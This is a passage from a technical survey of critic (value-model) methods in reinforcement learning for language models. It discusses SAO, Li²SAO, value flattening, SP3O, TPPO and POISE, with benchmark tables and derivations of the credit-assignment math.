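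SAO corrects for the age of the tokens with PPO's probability ratio, where the old probability is the one recorded when the system generated the token. If the ratio falls outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs, 0.2 to 4 in the coding runs), SAO drops the token from the policy update, which is stricter than PPO's clipping. Hou and colleagues accept some bias in return for not having to store old versions of the policy.

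The correction applies to the policy's objective. The critic still learns from the raw rewards of responses that older versions wrote, so asynchronous training adds to its lag. SAO has three measures to deal with this, besides pretraining the critic on a large set of responses:

- The critic's learning rate is five times the policy's.
- The critic makes two updates on each batch, and the policy makes one.
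- The critic's attention layers, which combine information across tokens, stay frozen. Only the mixture-of-experts layers, which process each token separately, keep learning.

The second critic update roughly doubles the critic's training computation but needs no new responses. Repeating a batch also gives the critic another chance to memorize it, so explained variance is a fair test only if the critic predicts a batch before training on it. Freezing the attention layers reduces training memory but makes the critic less adaptable. Hou and colleagues froze these layers because the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and they traced the excess to attention. They suggest that the pretrained attention layers already find the relevant tokens.

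They tested these choices on Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on mathematics with a Python tool. AIME scores average 16 evaluation runs and BeyondAIME scores average four.

| Variant | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after supervised fine-tuning | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Critic's attention layers also learn | 90.6 | 74.5 |
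| *VAPO* recipe, without dropping tokens | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Mean of the prompt's last eight rewards, no critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, with SAO's dropping of tokens | 93.5 | 70.8 |

The second critic update added five points on BeyondAIME and about two on AIME. It also clearly raised the critic's explained variance, but only after about 400 steps. SAO and the improved GRPO diverged from each other at around the same point, which fits the idea that the late gains come from a critic that keeps up with the policy, but doesn't prove it.

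The evidence for freezing attention is less consistent. Hou and colleagues conclude that freezing helps on complex reasoning, but it raised the score by 6.7 points on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, and by only 0.3 points on BeyondAIME, the harder test set.

The method without a critic ended about where it started. Its baseline is the mean of eight rewards from separate visits to the same prompt, so it lags further behind the policy than a critic would. But a stale baseline only adds noise, as the 0.3 example showed, and that seems unlikely to prevent nearly all learning. Something else in that run, perhaps its asynchronous updates, may have contributed.

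SAO also scored 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, where the improved GRPO scored 27.0% and the untrained model 23.0%. In these comparisons, SAO and GRPO differ in more than their baselines. Both train on 128 responses per batch, but SAO draws them from 128 prompts and GRPO from 16. *VAPO* found that, with a critic in both runs and the same total number of responses, 16 responses to each of 512 prompts beat one response to each of 8,192 prompts by five points. That result doesn't refute SAO, because it comes from synchronous training, where the policy doesn't change while a group finishes, but it does suggest that the advantage of single rollouts depends on the training system.

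Hou and colleagues also changed the reward while training a model on writing tasks. A language model judged quality and style, and they switched the preferred style twice, from cute to chuunibyou (the grandiose manner of a teenage fantasist) and then to classical. After each switch, SAO recovered faster and to a higher level than a run whose baseline was the mean of the last 128 rewards. They attribute the difference to the window's inertia. But if the batch size was 128, as in their other runs, each update would replace the whole window, so it could hardly cause much inertia. A more likely explanation is that a critic's prediction changes within a response. Once the policy has committed to the wrong style, the predicted value can drop, and later tokens are no longer penalized for that choice.

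### Waiting until the critic is ready

SAO depends on its pretrained critic, which isn't public. *Li²SAO*, from JD.com, reproduced the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without pretraining the critic, using ten steps of critic warm-up instead. When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on plain mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a Python tool. It reached zero at about step 30 on plain mathematics and step 36 with the tool.

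| Average AIME accuracy, reproduction of SAO minus GRPO | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mathematics | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool | −6.0 | +1.4 |

*Li²SAO* attributes the early deficit to the untrained critic. This fits the tool-use results, where the reproduction trailed from the first steps and caught up while explained variance rose from 0.1 to 0.4. It fits the plain mathematics results poorly, because there the reproduction kept level with GRPO on the training problems for about 50 steps and fell behind only after explained variance had turned positive. Part of the reason may be that the critic lagged behind the policy. The policy's AIME accuracy rose from 18.8% to 61.9% over the run, so a critic trained in the early steps would soon have been far too pessimistic. *Li²SAO* does not test this, and instead proposes that token-level credit has little to improve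 in single-turn solutions.

To address this, it delays using the critic to train the policy. At first the policy trains on GRPO's group advantages with eight responses per prompt, while the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus the group mean. Subtracting the mean stops the critic from lowering its loss merely by learning which prompts are easy. Training switches permanently to single rollouts and GAE once, for ten steps in a row, the critic's explained variance on these centred rewards exceeds 0.2 and it ranks a successful response above a failed one more than 65% of the time. Regardless of these conditions, the switch happens no earlier than step 60 and no later than step 150.

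After 500 steps this hybrid scored 67.0% on plain mathematics, against 63.6% for GRPO and 61.9% for the reproduction. With the tool it scored 64.6%, against 61.8% and 63.2%. The switch creates an abrupt mismatch that resembles lag. A critic trained on centred rewards predicts about 0 at a prompt that the policy solves 60% of the time, and GAE then treats that 0 as a prediction of the full reward. At the high $\lambda$ values of this recipe, most of this error acts as a baseline, which may be why the mismatch did no visible harm.

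The frozen value model described earlier does not follow the policy as it changes, while GenAC, a critic that reasons in text, receives information about the current policy as input.

### Trajectories in pieces and the return to critics in GLM-5.2

An agent that works for hundreds of tool calls fills its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Many systems handle this with compaction, in which the agent summarizes its progress and continues from the summary instead of the full history. Compaction splits one attempt into several segments, and each later one begins with a different summary.

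Group baselines work poorly on such data. The responses in a GRPO group are comparable because they share a prompt, but after the first compaction two attempts at the same task no longer share a starting point. One attempt's second segment might begin with the bug already located and another's with nothing found, so the average of their rewards isn't a good baseline for either. A group method can still compare whole attempts and give every segment its attempt's result, which is correct on average but very coarse. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the value of one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on further compactions, so a reward for the whole trajectory is a poor measure of any single summary. It proposes a separate signal that evaluates each compaction directly.

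Differences in the number of segments per attempt also distort the weighting. Suppose two of four attempts succeed within one segment and the other two fail after four segments each. The group advantages are +0.5 for each success and −0.5 for each failure, which sum to zero across the attempts. If the training loss averages over the tokens of each segment separately, the failures contribute eight terms and the successes two, so failures carry 80% of the weight.

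A critic needs no matching segments because it predicts a value from whatever text the agent currently sees, including a fresh summary. If the prediction falls from 0.6 before a compaction to 0.35 after it, the summary immediately receives negative credit. This works only if the critic is accurate on summaries. As the policy learns to write better summaries, the critic's predictions can lag behind, and the lag can reverse the sign of the credit.

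Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, moved back to a critic for this kind of work. Hou and colleagues, whose two lead authors did the research as interns there, state that the company used SAO in the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, earlier GLM models were trained with GRPO. GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team divided attempts into pieces and couldn't easily average them, so it switched to PPO with a critic. DeepLearning.AI's later article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the next model kept both single-rollout training and compacted segments. This is good evidence that a critic is workable at that scale, but it doesn't show how much the critic contributed, since the SAO paper's controlled comparisons all use the 30-billion-parameter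 model.

*CompactionRL* (2026) tests this more directly on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. It compared PPO, which used a critic to compute token-level advantages, with a group method that gave all segments of an attempt the same advantage. PPO scored 4.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The standard deviations reported for the base model were 1.9 and 1.6 points, so the gaps probably exceed evaluation noise, though perhaps not the variation between training runs. PPO both replaced the group baseline and introduced token-level credit, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

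Group methods can also be adapted to segments. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training agents that do long web research, uses no critic and reweights each segment's advantage according to its length. This corrects the imbalance in the four-attempt example but leaves the credit as coarse as before.

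## How well critics follow value within a response

A critic can stay up to date with the policy and still be of little use for token-level credit, because it may predict only how easy each prompt is. Suppose the policy solves half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the critic predicts 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly at every token. Its explained variance is 0.64, which looks good, but its predictions never change within a response, so they contain no information about which tokens helped.

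Li and colleagues observed a milder version of this in *Unlocking the Critic*. They cut 1,024 responses at increasing lengths and measured how often the critic ranked a prefix that went on to succeed above one that went on to fail. After 256 tokens it did so 96% of the time, largely because it recognized hard problems. Among attempts at the same problem, its accuracy started near chance and rose to 60% at 1,024 tokens and 84% at 4,096. A critic can thus learn to tell good attempts from bad ones as a response progresses. But this test compares different responses, whereas token credit depends on how the prediction changes from one prefix to the next within a single response.

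### Checking predictions against sampled continuations

To estimate the true value of a prefix, researchers let the policy finish it $K$ times and count the successes, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate. If the true value is $p$, the estimate is correct on average and has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

| Continuations $K$ | Standard error at $p = 0.5$ | Standard error at $p = 0.9$ | Standard error of a change between two prefixes near 0.5 |
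|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.236 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.044 |

The standard error of a change in value between two prefixes is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single value estimate, because each prefix needs its own sample of continuations. A change of 0.2 is less than one standard error with 9 continuations per prefix and a little over two with 64.

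Sampling noise also raises a critic's measured error. The average squared difference between a prediction $V$ and the estimate is $(V-p)^2 + p(1-p)/K$, so at $p = 0.5$ and $K = 9$ a perfect critic would still have a mean squared error of 0.028.

The VinePPO paper, which introduced a method that estimates values by sampling continuations during training, argued early on that critics are too unreliable to keep. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Hista and Numca* with a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter policy. They sampled about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems and estimated each prefix's value from 20 continuations. A critic trained on other responses had a mean absolute error of 0.161, while using the average reward of 40 responses to the same problem as the prediction gave an error of 0.164. The critic's predictions also clustered tightly around that average.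 When the critic was trained on the same data it was tested on, its error fell to 0.152. Because each value was estimated from only 20 continuations, even a perfect critic would show an error of up to about 0.09, so these figures understate the differences between methods.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well a few extra continuations estimate the value. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the critic was more accurate than one continuation and less accurate than two on all five kinds of problems.

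### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call it value flattening when a critic's predictions stay nearly constant within a response while the true value changes sharply. They trained the open model Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO at $\lambda = 1$ on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and checked the critic at 19 evenly spaced positions in each of 64 responses.

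At every position they sampled 128 continuations, then added batches of 64 until the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 0.04 to either side or the total reached 256. Near $p = 0.5$, 256 continuations still leave a margin of about 0.06, so the interval can't get that narrow. The check took between 156,000 and 311,000 continuations of up to 8,192 tokens each, so developers can't run it at every training step.

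The sampled values changed by widely varying amounts between neighbouring positions, while the critic's predicted changes stayed close to zero and sometimes had the wrong sign. The individual curves in the paper are selected examples with large changes in value, but the comparison across positions shows the same mismatch. During training, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, and a smaller share of the variation in its predictions occurred within responses.

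A test outside language models shows the same pattern. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid and earns 1 if it reaches the goal, or 0 if it falls into a hole or runs out of time. The value of a cell is the probability of reaching the goal from it, so the critic's estimates can be checked against the correct values. When Li, Yan and colleagues enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's estimates became smoother across cells and less accurate. The critic also gets less experience of each cell in a larger grid, so the errors could come from the number of states, a shortage of data, or both.

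Flattening may not affect every critic equally. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained a critic for a 35-billion-parameter model. The critic's prediction rose when a response found candidate values and again when it settled on the requested term. The evidence is a few worked examples, and we can't tell from them how often the critic misses such a step.

### Does squared error reward flat predictions?

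At $\lambda_{\text{critic}} = 1$, every prefix of a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ the average prediction over the $T$ tokens. Writing each error as $(v_t - \bar{v}) + (\bar{v} - R)$ and squaring it gives a cross term that sums to zero, because the deviations from an average cancel. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - R)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar{v} - R)^2}_{\text{fit}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - \bar{v})^2}_{\text{variance within the response}}$$

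If a critic predicts 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in a successful response, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which average 0.357. The average prediction is 0.5, so the fit term is 0.25. The variance term is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3 = 0.107, and the two terms add up to 0.357. A critic that predicted 0.5 throughout would have a loss of only 0.25. Li, Yan and colleagues therefore describe the variance term as an implicit variance penalty that pushes the critic toward flat predictions.

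The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that the loss favours flat critics. The fit term depends on the same predictions, and over many responses it rewards variation that carries information. Suppose a prompt is worth 0.5, and the policy's next step moves the value to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability:

| Critic | Fit term | Variance term | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 0.5 at both prefixes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
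| Accurate, 0.5 and then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The accurate critic's variation adds 0.04 to its loss, but its better fit removes 0.12. In general, the expected loss at a prefix with true value $p$ is $(V - p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest at $V = p$ whatever the critic predicts elsewhere. Wang and colleagues include the same proof in *TPPO*. Value flattening would not occur with unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, so it must come from finite data, the critic's limits and the optimization.

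Finite data can make a critic's predictions flat within a response. Responses to the same prompt usually diverge within a few tokens, and after that each prefix occurs once, with one outcome, so the critic minimizes its training loss by predicting 1 throughout a successful response and 0 throughout a failed one. As a critic memorizes its data, its predictions therefore become flat within each response, even as they separate successes from failures better.

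A limited critic's predictions can also be flat because it can't check the mathematics. In the running example, the value after the sound opening is 0.7. Suppose the policy then writes the wrong sign 25% of the time, which lowers the value to 0.1, and the right sign otherwise, which raises it to 0.9. A critic that can't tell the two signs apart has the lowest loss if it predicts 0.7 after both. Changing the loss wouldn't help, because the critic still couldn't tell which sign was right.

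A critic can also learn misleading patterns from its training data. Shen and colleagues found that only 5.0% of their starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic pretrained only on the starting policy's responses can learn to predict failure for long responses regardless of their content. Pretraining on responses from policies of different strengths gave higher explained variance early in training, but the amount of pretraining data also differed.

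### Near-identical gradients from neighbouring tokens

Li, Yan and colleagues identify a second cause in the optimization. Two neighbouring prefixes share all but one token, so the network's internal representations of them, $h_t$ and $h_{t+1}$, are nearly the same. If the critic's output is $w^\top h_t$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$ is

$$2(v_t - R)\,h_t$$

When the reward $R$ is 0 or 1 and the critic's predictions lie between the two, the error $v_t - R$ has the same sign at every token of a response. Thousands of tokens therefore push the critic in almost the same direction, up after a success and down after a failure. In the reported measurements, gradients from different tokens stayed closely aligned throughout training, though less so for tokens farther apart.

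A critic needs gradients that differ between positions to correct errors in how its predictions change within a response, because the part of the gradient that all positions share moves every prediction up or down together. This could plausibly lead a critic to learn the overall level first and the changes slowly, if at all.

Shen and colleagues found another imbalance in the critic's gradients. In the first ten pretraining updates, the new output layer produced over 99% of the squared gradient norm, though it has only 2,048 parameters. Limiting the total gradient norm therefore also shrinks the updates to the rest of the network. But raising the limit from 1 to 10 left the final pretraining loss at 0.20, so this imbalance can't account for much of the critic's error.

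### Supervising three states per response

As a remedy, Li, Yan and colleagues propose SP3O (sparse proximal policy optimization), which changes only where the critic's loss applies. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy update is the same as in PPO. But the squared error counts only at the tokens 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus a fourth at 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens.

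Each critic was compared with values sampled from its own policy. SP3O reduced the mean squared error of the value profile by 36% at the 30% mark of the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The SP3O critic receives its training signal at these positions, so the figures don't show how well it predicts values at the tokens in between.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 8.0 points higher than with standard PPO for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.0 points higher for the 8-billion one. On six tests of general reasoning the gains were 7.3 and 2.0 points. The ablations, all on the smaller model, give some idea of why:

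| Critic supervision | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every token (standard PPO) | 37.6 |
| Three random positions | 36.6 |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.7 |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, without the late fourth position | 44.1 |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, with it | 45.6 |

The late position mattered more for text quality than for accuracy. Without it, 18.3% of responses were repetitive, compared with 1.1% when it was included. In a separate sweep, training reward was highest with three, four or eight positions and fell back towards that of standard PPO with 16 or 64.

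The variance penalty doesn't explain these results. The same split applies to three predictions as to 8,000, with the same weight on the variance term, and three widely spaced predictions vary about as much as the whole sequence does. Redundant gradients are a more likely explanation, but the results with random placement are evidence against it. The closest two of three random positions are, on average, an eighth of the response apart, which is hundreds of tokens in a long response. Their gradients should overlap far less than those of neighbouring tokens, yet random placement removed the entire gain.

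Sparse supervision also changes how much each response counts. Standard PPO averages the loss over tokens, so a response of 8,000 tokens counts 80 times as much as one of 100. SP3O gives each response three or four loss terms. Random placement also equalizes the weights, so equal weighting can't be the whole explanation either. Fixed positions may help because they always cover the end of the response, or part of the difference may be variation between runs, which Li, Yan and colleagues describe as non-negligible.

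### Value changes as log-odds updates

Wang and colleagues keep the loss on every token and instead change how the critic builds its predictions. Their method, TPPO (tracking-value PPO), starts from Bayes' rule. With a right-or-wrong reward, appending a token $a_t$ is new evidence about whether the response will succeed:

$$V(s_{t+1}) = \Pr(R=1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \frac{V(s_t)\,\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

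Here $\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)$ is how often the policy writes this token next, counting only the continuations that succeed. The probability of failure follows the same rule:

$$1 - V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{\left(1-V(s_t)\right)\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the shared denominator. Taking logarithms, and writing $\text{logit}\,V$ for the log-odds $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, gives

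$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

Each token therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success. This amount is positive if the token is more common in successes than in failures. In the running example, the wrong sign appears in 3.6% of the successful continuations (0.25 × 0.1/0.7) and 75% of the failed ones (0.25 × 0.9/0.3). The ratio of the two is 1/21, so the wrong sign adds ln(1/21) = −3.04 to the log-odds.

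| Prefix | Value | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.5 | 0 | |
| After the sound opening | 0.7 | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| After the sign error | 0.1 | −2.20 | −3.04 |

The final token brings the value to 0, where the log-odds are minus infinity, so the formula needs values strictly between 0 and 1.

The TPPO critic copies this additive form. Its network outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, and the prediction is the sigmoid $\sigma$ (the inverse of the log-odds function) of the running total:

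$$V_\phi(s_t) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=0}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\right)$$

The output at the prompt is the starting log-odds, and each later output is an increment added to it. All of them are trained with cross-entropy against the final reward, and no increment has its own target. For a response with $T$ predictions, the gradient for increment $i$ is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \geq i}\left(V_\phi(s_t) - R\right)$, because the increment affects every prediction from $i$ onward. Early increments therefore receive much larger corrections than late ones.

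The identity constrains the true values but not the learned ones. Any sequence of predictions between 0 and 1 can be written as a running total of increments, so a standard critic with a sigmoid could produce the same predictions, though the cumulative form changes which ones are easy to learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training need not recover the true log-odds updates.

The learned increments suggest that the critic doesn't capture single decisive tokens. They had a mean of −0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.002, so the sign error's change of −3.04 would be about 1,450 standard deviations from the mean. The critic has to spread such a drop over many tokens. The starting log-odds averaged −0.027, a prediction of about 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If those statistics cover different prompts, the critic starts from nearly the same prediction for easy and hard prompts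 and separates them only as the increments add up. A version with a separate output layer for the starting value varied far more at the prompt (a standard deviation of 0.30) but trained less stably.

### How often critics predict the right direction

To test TPPO, Wang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 64 training prompts at five points in a training run of Qwen3-8B-Base. They estimated values at nine positions in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length, by sampling 128 continuations from each. They checked whether the critic's predicted change in value between neighbouring positions had the same sign as the change in these estimates.

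The standard PPO critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the policy correctly noted that $\sin^2 x = 0$ at $a = 0$, then wrongly claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The sampled value fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

These percentages leave out intervals with no sampled change, which made up about a third of the PPO intervals at the first checkpoint and half at the last. A stricter version of the test keeps only changes larger than one standard error. Sampling noise still affects it, because when the true change equals one standard error, the sampled change has the wrong sign 16% of the time. Noise in the reference moves any critic's score towards 50%, so it can make a good critic look mediocre, but it doesn't explain a score well below 50%.

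Freezing the policy removes the differences between training runs. In the frozen-policy comparison of losses described earlier, the cumulative critic was right 52.71% of the time, against 50.70% for the standard critic with the same cross-entropy loss. Under the stricter test, the scores were 53.94% and 51.14%. The critics' 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly in both cases.

It is also questionable to treat 50% as chance. The true value must stay the same on average over the policy's choices, but it need not rise as often as it falls. In the sign example, it rises from 0.7 to 0.9 three times out of four and falls to 0.1 once, so a critic that always predicted a rise would be right 75% of the time. The TPPO critic's increments are slightly negative on average, so it may tend to predict a fall. Wang and colleagues do not compare it with a rule that always predicts the same direction,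 so a two-point lead is weak evidence that the critic tracks the reasoning.

### Why the benchmark gains are so large

The policies improved far more than the direction scores would suggest. The table shows average accuracy on the same seven mathematics benchmarks for both remedies:

| Model | Study | Untrained | GRPO | Standard PPO | Modified critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | SP3O | 18.0 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
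| Qwen3-4B-Base | TPPO | 18.0 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SP3O | 23.6 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | TPPO | 23.1 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |

Both studies mainly used $\lambda = 1$, so a better critic could help only by reducing noise or through its effects on clipping. At a prefix with true value $p$ where the critic predicts $V$, the mean squared credit is $p(1-p) + (V-p)^2$. If the response has already gone wrong, so that $p = 0.05$, and the critic still predicts 0.5, the mean squared credit is 0.25. A perfect critic would lower it to about 0.05.

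A critic can therefore remove much of the noise late in a response if its predictions are at roughly the right level, even if it does not detect when the value changed. The TPPO critic had a lower average error than the PPO critic at every tested position on AIME responses. It also outperformed PPO at $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$ values of 1, 0.95 and 0.

Part of the improvement in level comes from keeping predictions between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - V$, so any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 makes it positive in every successful response and negative in every failed one. The sampled reference has the same sign unless all 128 continuations ended the same way. TPPO's sigmoid therefore ensures the right sign, while the standard critic's linear output can exceed 1 or fall below 0. Wang and colleagues report that the sign of TPPO's advantages agreed with the reference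 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's did at the last four checkpoints, but they present this as better credit assignment. Bounding the output also steadied training in the experiments of Qi and colleagues, who did not try to model changes in value. Cross-entropy alone improved on squared error, but TPPO reached higher accuracy still.

The reported gains depend partly on how well the PPO baseline performed. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored almost the same in both studies, which suggests similar evaluations. Yet standard PPO reached 48.5 in one and 37.5 in the other. This 11-point difference is larger than TPPO's gain. The studies differed in their training problems and in details of their recipes. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, PPO scored 57.6 and TPPO 73.1, but the untrained model scored 61.9, so part of that gap arose because PPO made the model worse. On Llama 3.2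 3B, TPPO led PPO by 3.6 points but GRPO by only 0.9. The two papers also share six authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Other changes to the critic improve PPO without targeting value flattening. *EasyPPO* (Gonzalez, 2026) traces instability to prompts with very noisy rewards, which can dominate the critic's updates in a finite batch. The method divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled rewards, uses somewhat smaller critic batches, and excludes responses that hit the length limit from the policy's update but not the critic's. Its best scores exceeded PPO's by a relative 14.9% on a programming task, 9.5% on search and 2.3% on AIME 2024. Shen and colleagues gained 4.1 points over an improved GRPO on their 35-billion-parameter model. They used better critic pretraining and an ordinary output layer, but their method also selected prompts by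 difficulty.

The TPPO experiments include SPPO (sequence-level PPO), which gives every token in a response the same baseline, a learned prediction of the policy's success on the prompt. SPPO scored 35.6 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 38.0 on the 8-billion one, slightly above standard PPO in both cases. The standard critic's changes in value within a response therefore appear to have added nothing useful. TPPO scored 6.0 and 7.9 points higher than SPPO, so a better estimate of how hard each prompt is does not fully explain its advantage.

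## Smaller critics, critics built on the policy, and critics that reason

The usual critic, a full-size language model with a scalar head, can read a response about as well as the policy that generated it, but training it takes a lot of compute. *Bringing Value Models Back* estimates this compute by counting two operations per parameter for each token a model generates or reads, and six for each token it trains on. By this count, the policy uses 10 operations per parameter for each response token, and a full-size critic adds 8. Developers can reduce this compute by using a smaller critic or by getting values from the policy itself. GenAC instead uses more compute, on a critic that reasons in text before it predicts a value.

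### A value head on the policy's own network

To choose the next token, the policy already computes an internal representation $h_t$ of every prefix. A scalar head that reads $h_t$ gives a value at each token for almost no extra computation. The PPO paper by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues allows for this design with a joint objective, in which a coefficient $c$ weighs the critic's error against the policy's clipped objective:

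$$L(\theta) = L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) - c\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V_\theta(s_t) - \hat{V}_t\right)^2\right]$$

Their own robotics policies used separate networks.

When the policy and critic share layers, each step that improves the value predictions also changes the policy. PPO's clipping doesn't limit this change because it applies only to the policy's part of the objective. Suppose a token has probability 0.30 and an advantage of zero, so the policy's part of the objective doesn't push its probability in either direction. If the critic's part of the update happens to raise the token's logit by 0.5, its probability rises to 0.41. That is 1.38 times its old value, past the usual clipping limit of 1.2, and nothing in the objective lowers it again.

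Shared layers also have only one learning rate and one number of updates, whereas recipes with separate networks usually train the critic faster than the policy. The critic's gradients, which were much larger than the policy's in SAO, would dominate a shared update unless $c$ were small, and a small $c$ slows the critic's learning. Policy updates interfere with the critic too, because they change $h_t$ and therefore the head's predictions.

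Developers can prevent the first kind of interference by using the value loss to update only the head. The head can then use only what the policy's representation already contains. POISE shows how much a very simple head can recover from that representation.

### POISE and the policy's internal states

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, introduce POISE (policy optimization with internal state value estimation). It estimates one value per prompt, so every token of a response gets the same credit, as in GRPO. Its purpose is to get a good baseline from few responses to each prompt. If a batch has $B$ responses, $m$ to each prompt, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

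$$\text{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\Sigma_w + m\,\Sigma_b\right)$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the variation between prompts. GRPO needs a large $m$ for an accurate group mean, which increases the second term. Going from eight responses per prompt to two cuts that term to a quarter.

POISE uses two responses per prompt. Each training step works as follows, with the settings for Qwen3-4B:

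1. During the pass that computes token probabilities for the policy update, record the hidden states at layer 19. Average them over the last 10 tokens of the prompt and, separately, over the last 10 tokens of the reasoning.
2. Add three averages of the policy's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token), taken over the whole response, the reasoning and the answer. This gives 5,123 numbers per response.
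3. Use a linear regression to predict a baseline from one response's numbers, and apply that baseline to the other response.
4. Refit the regression on recent responses, with the reward of the other response as the target.

The swap in the third step satisfies the independence condition for baselines. A baseline computed from the same response it is applied to rises when that response looks promising, which reduces the credit given to features that accompany success. Removing the swap lowered average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.1 to 40.7, although that version also used one response per prompt instead of two.

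Choi and colleagues compared the regression with a separately trained critic, each trained on 4,096 examples, for four policies of 1.5 to 120 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics, coding, tool-use and instruction-following tasks. They measured both against the policy's success rate over eight responses to each unseen prompt. The regression had the lower mean absolute error in 16 of the 20 comparisons and the higher correlation in 18. For Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, its error was 0.141, compared with 0.262 for the critic. Eight responses give only a noisy estimate of the success rate, so even a perfect predictor would show an error of about 0.14 on prompts that the policy solves half the time.

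This comparison gives the regression an advantage, because the critic read only the prompt while the regression also used a complete attempt at the problem. The 4,096 examples are also few for a model with billions of weights. On coding prompts, the 4-billion-parameter critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the success rate, which looks more like a failure to train than a limit of critics.

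The regression got most of its information from the attempt. On mathematics, its correlation with the success rate was 0.82 using only the hidden states from the end of the reasoning, 0.78 using only entropy, and 0.57 using only the prompt's hidden states. The full-size critic, which also had only the prompt, reached 0.68 in a very similar test. POISE's advantage in accuracy therefore seems to come more from having access to the attempt than from using the policy's hidden states.

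In the main experiment, the policies trained on 92,000 prompts from six domains. The table shows the average score on 17 benchmarks:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO, full-size token-level critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

DAPO is a version of GRPO that, among other changes, skips prompts whose responses all get the same reward. RLOO had the same setup as POISE except that it used the other response's reward as its baseline, so the gap of about 1.6 points between them measures the gain from predicting the baseline.

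The evidence that POISE beats PPO is weaker. On Qwen3-4B, its lead comes entirely from the two logic benchmarks, where POISE averaged 22.3 and PPO 13.5. On the other 15, PPO was ahead by about 0.2 points. The PPO critic also used a clipped regression loss instead of the cross-entropy or categorical losses that beat squared error in other experiments.

POISE trains a few thousand weights for each of three regressions (mathematics, coding and everything else) instead of billions, and it needs no extra pass through the policy. Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues compared its predictions with eight fresh responses per prompt, and its accuracy stayed steady as the policy improved. The regressions are refitted on recent responses at every step, so they have little time to fall behind the policy. Choi and colleagues leave token-level values to future work. That extension would not be simple, because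 a baseline for token $t$ may not use the text after $t$, and the end of the reasoning was the most informative input. Another response's hidden states would still be available, but they contain no information about how this response is going.

### AsyPPO and small critics

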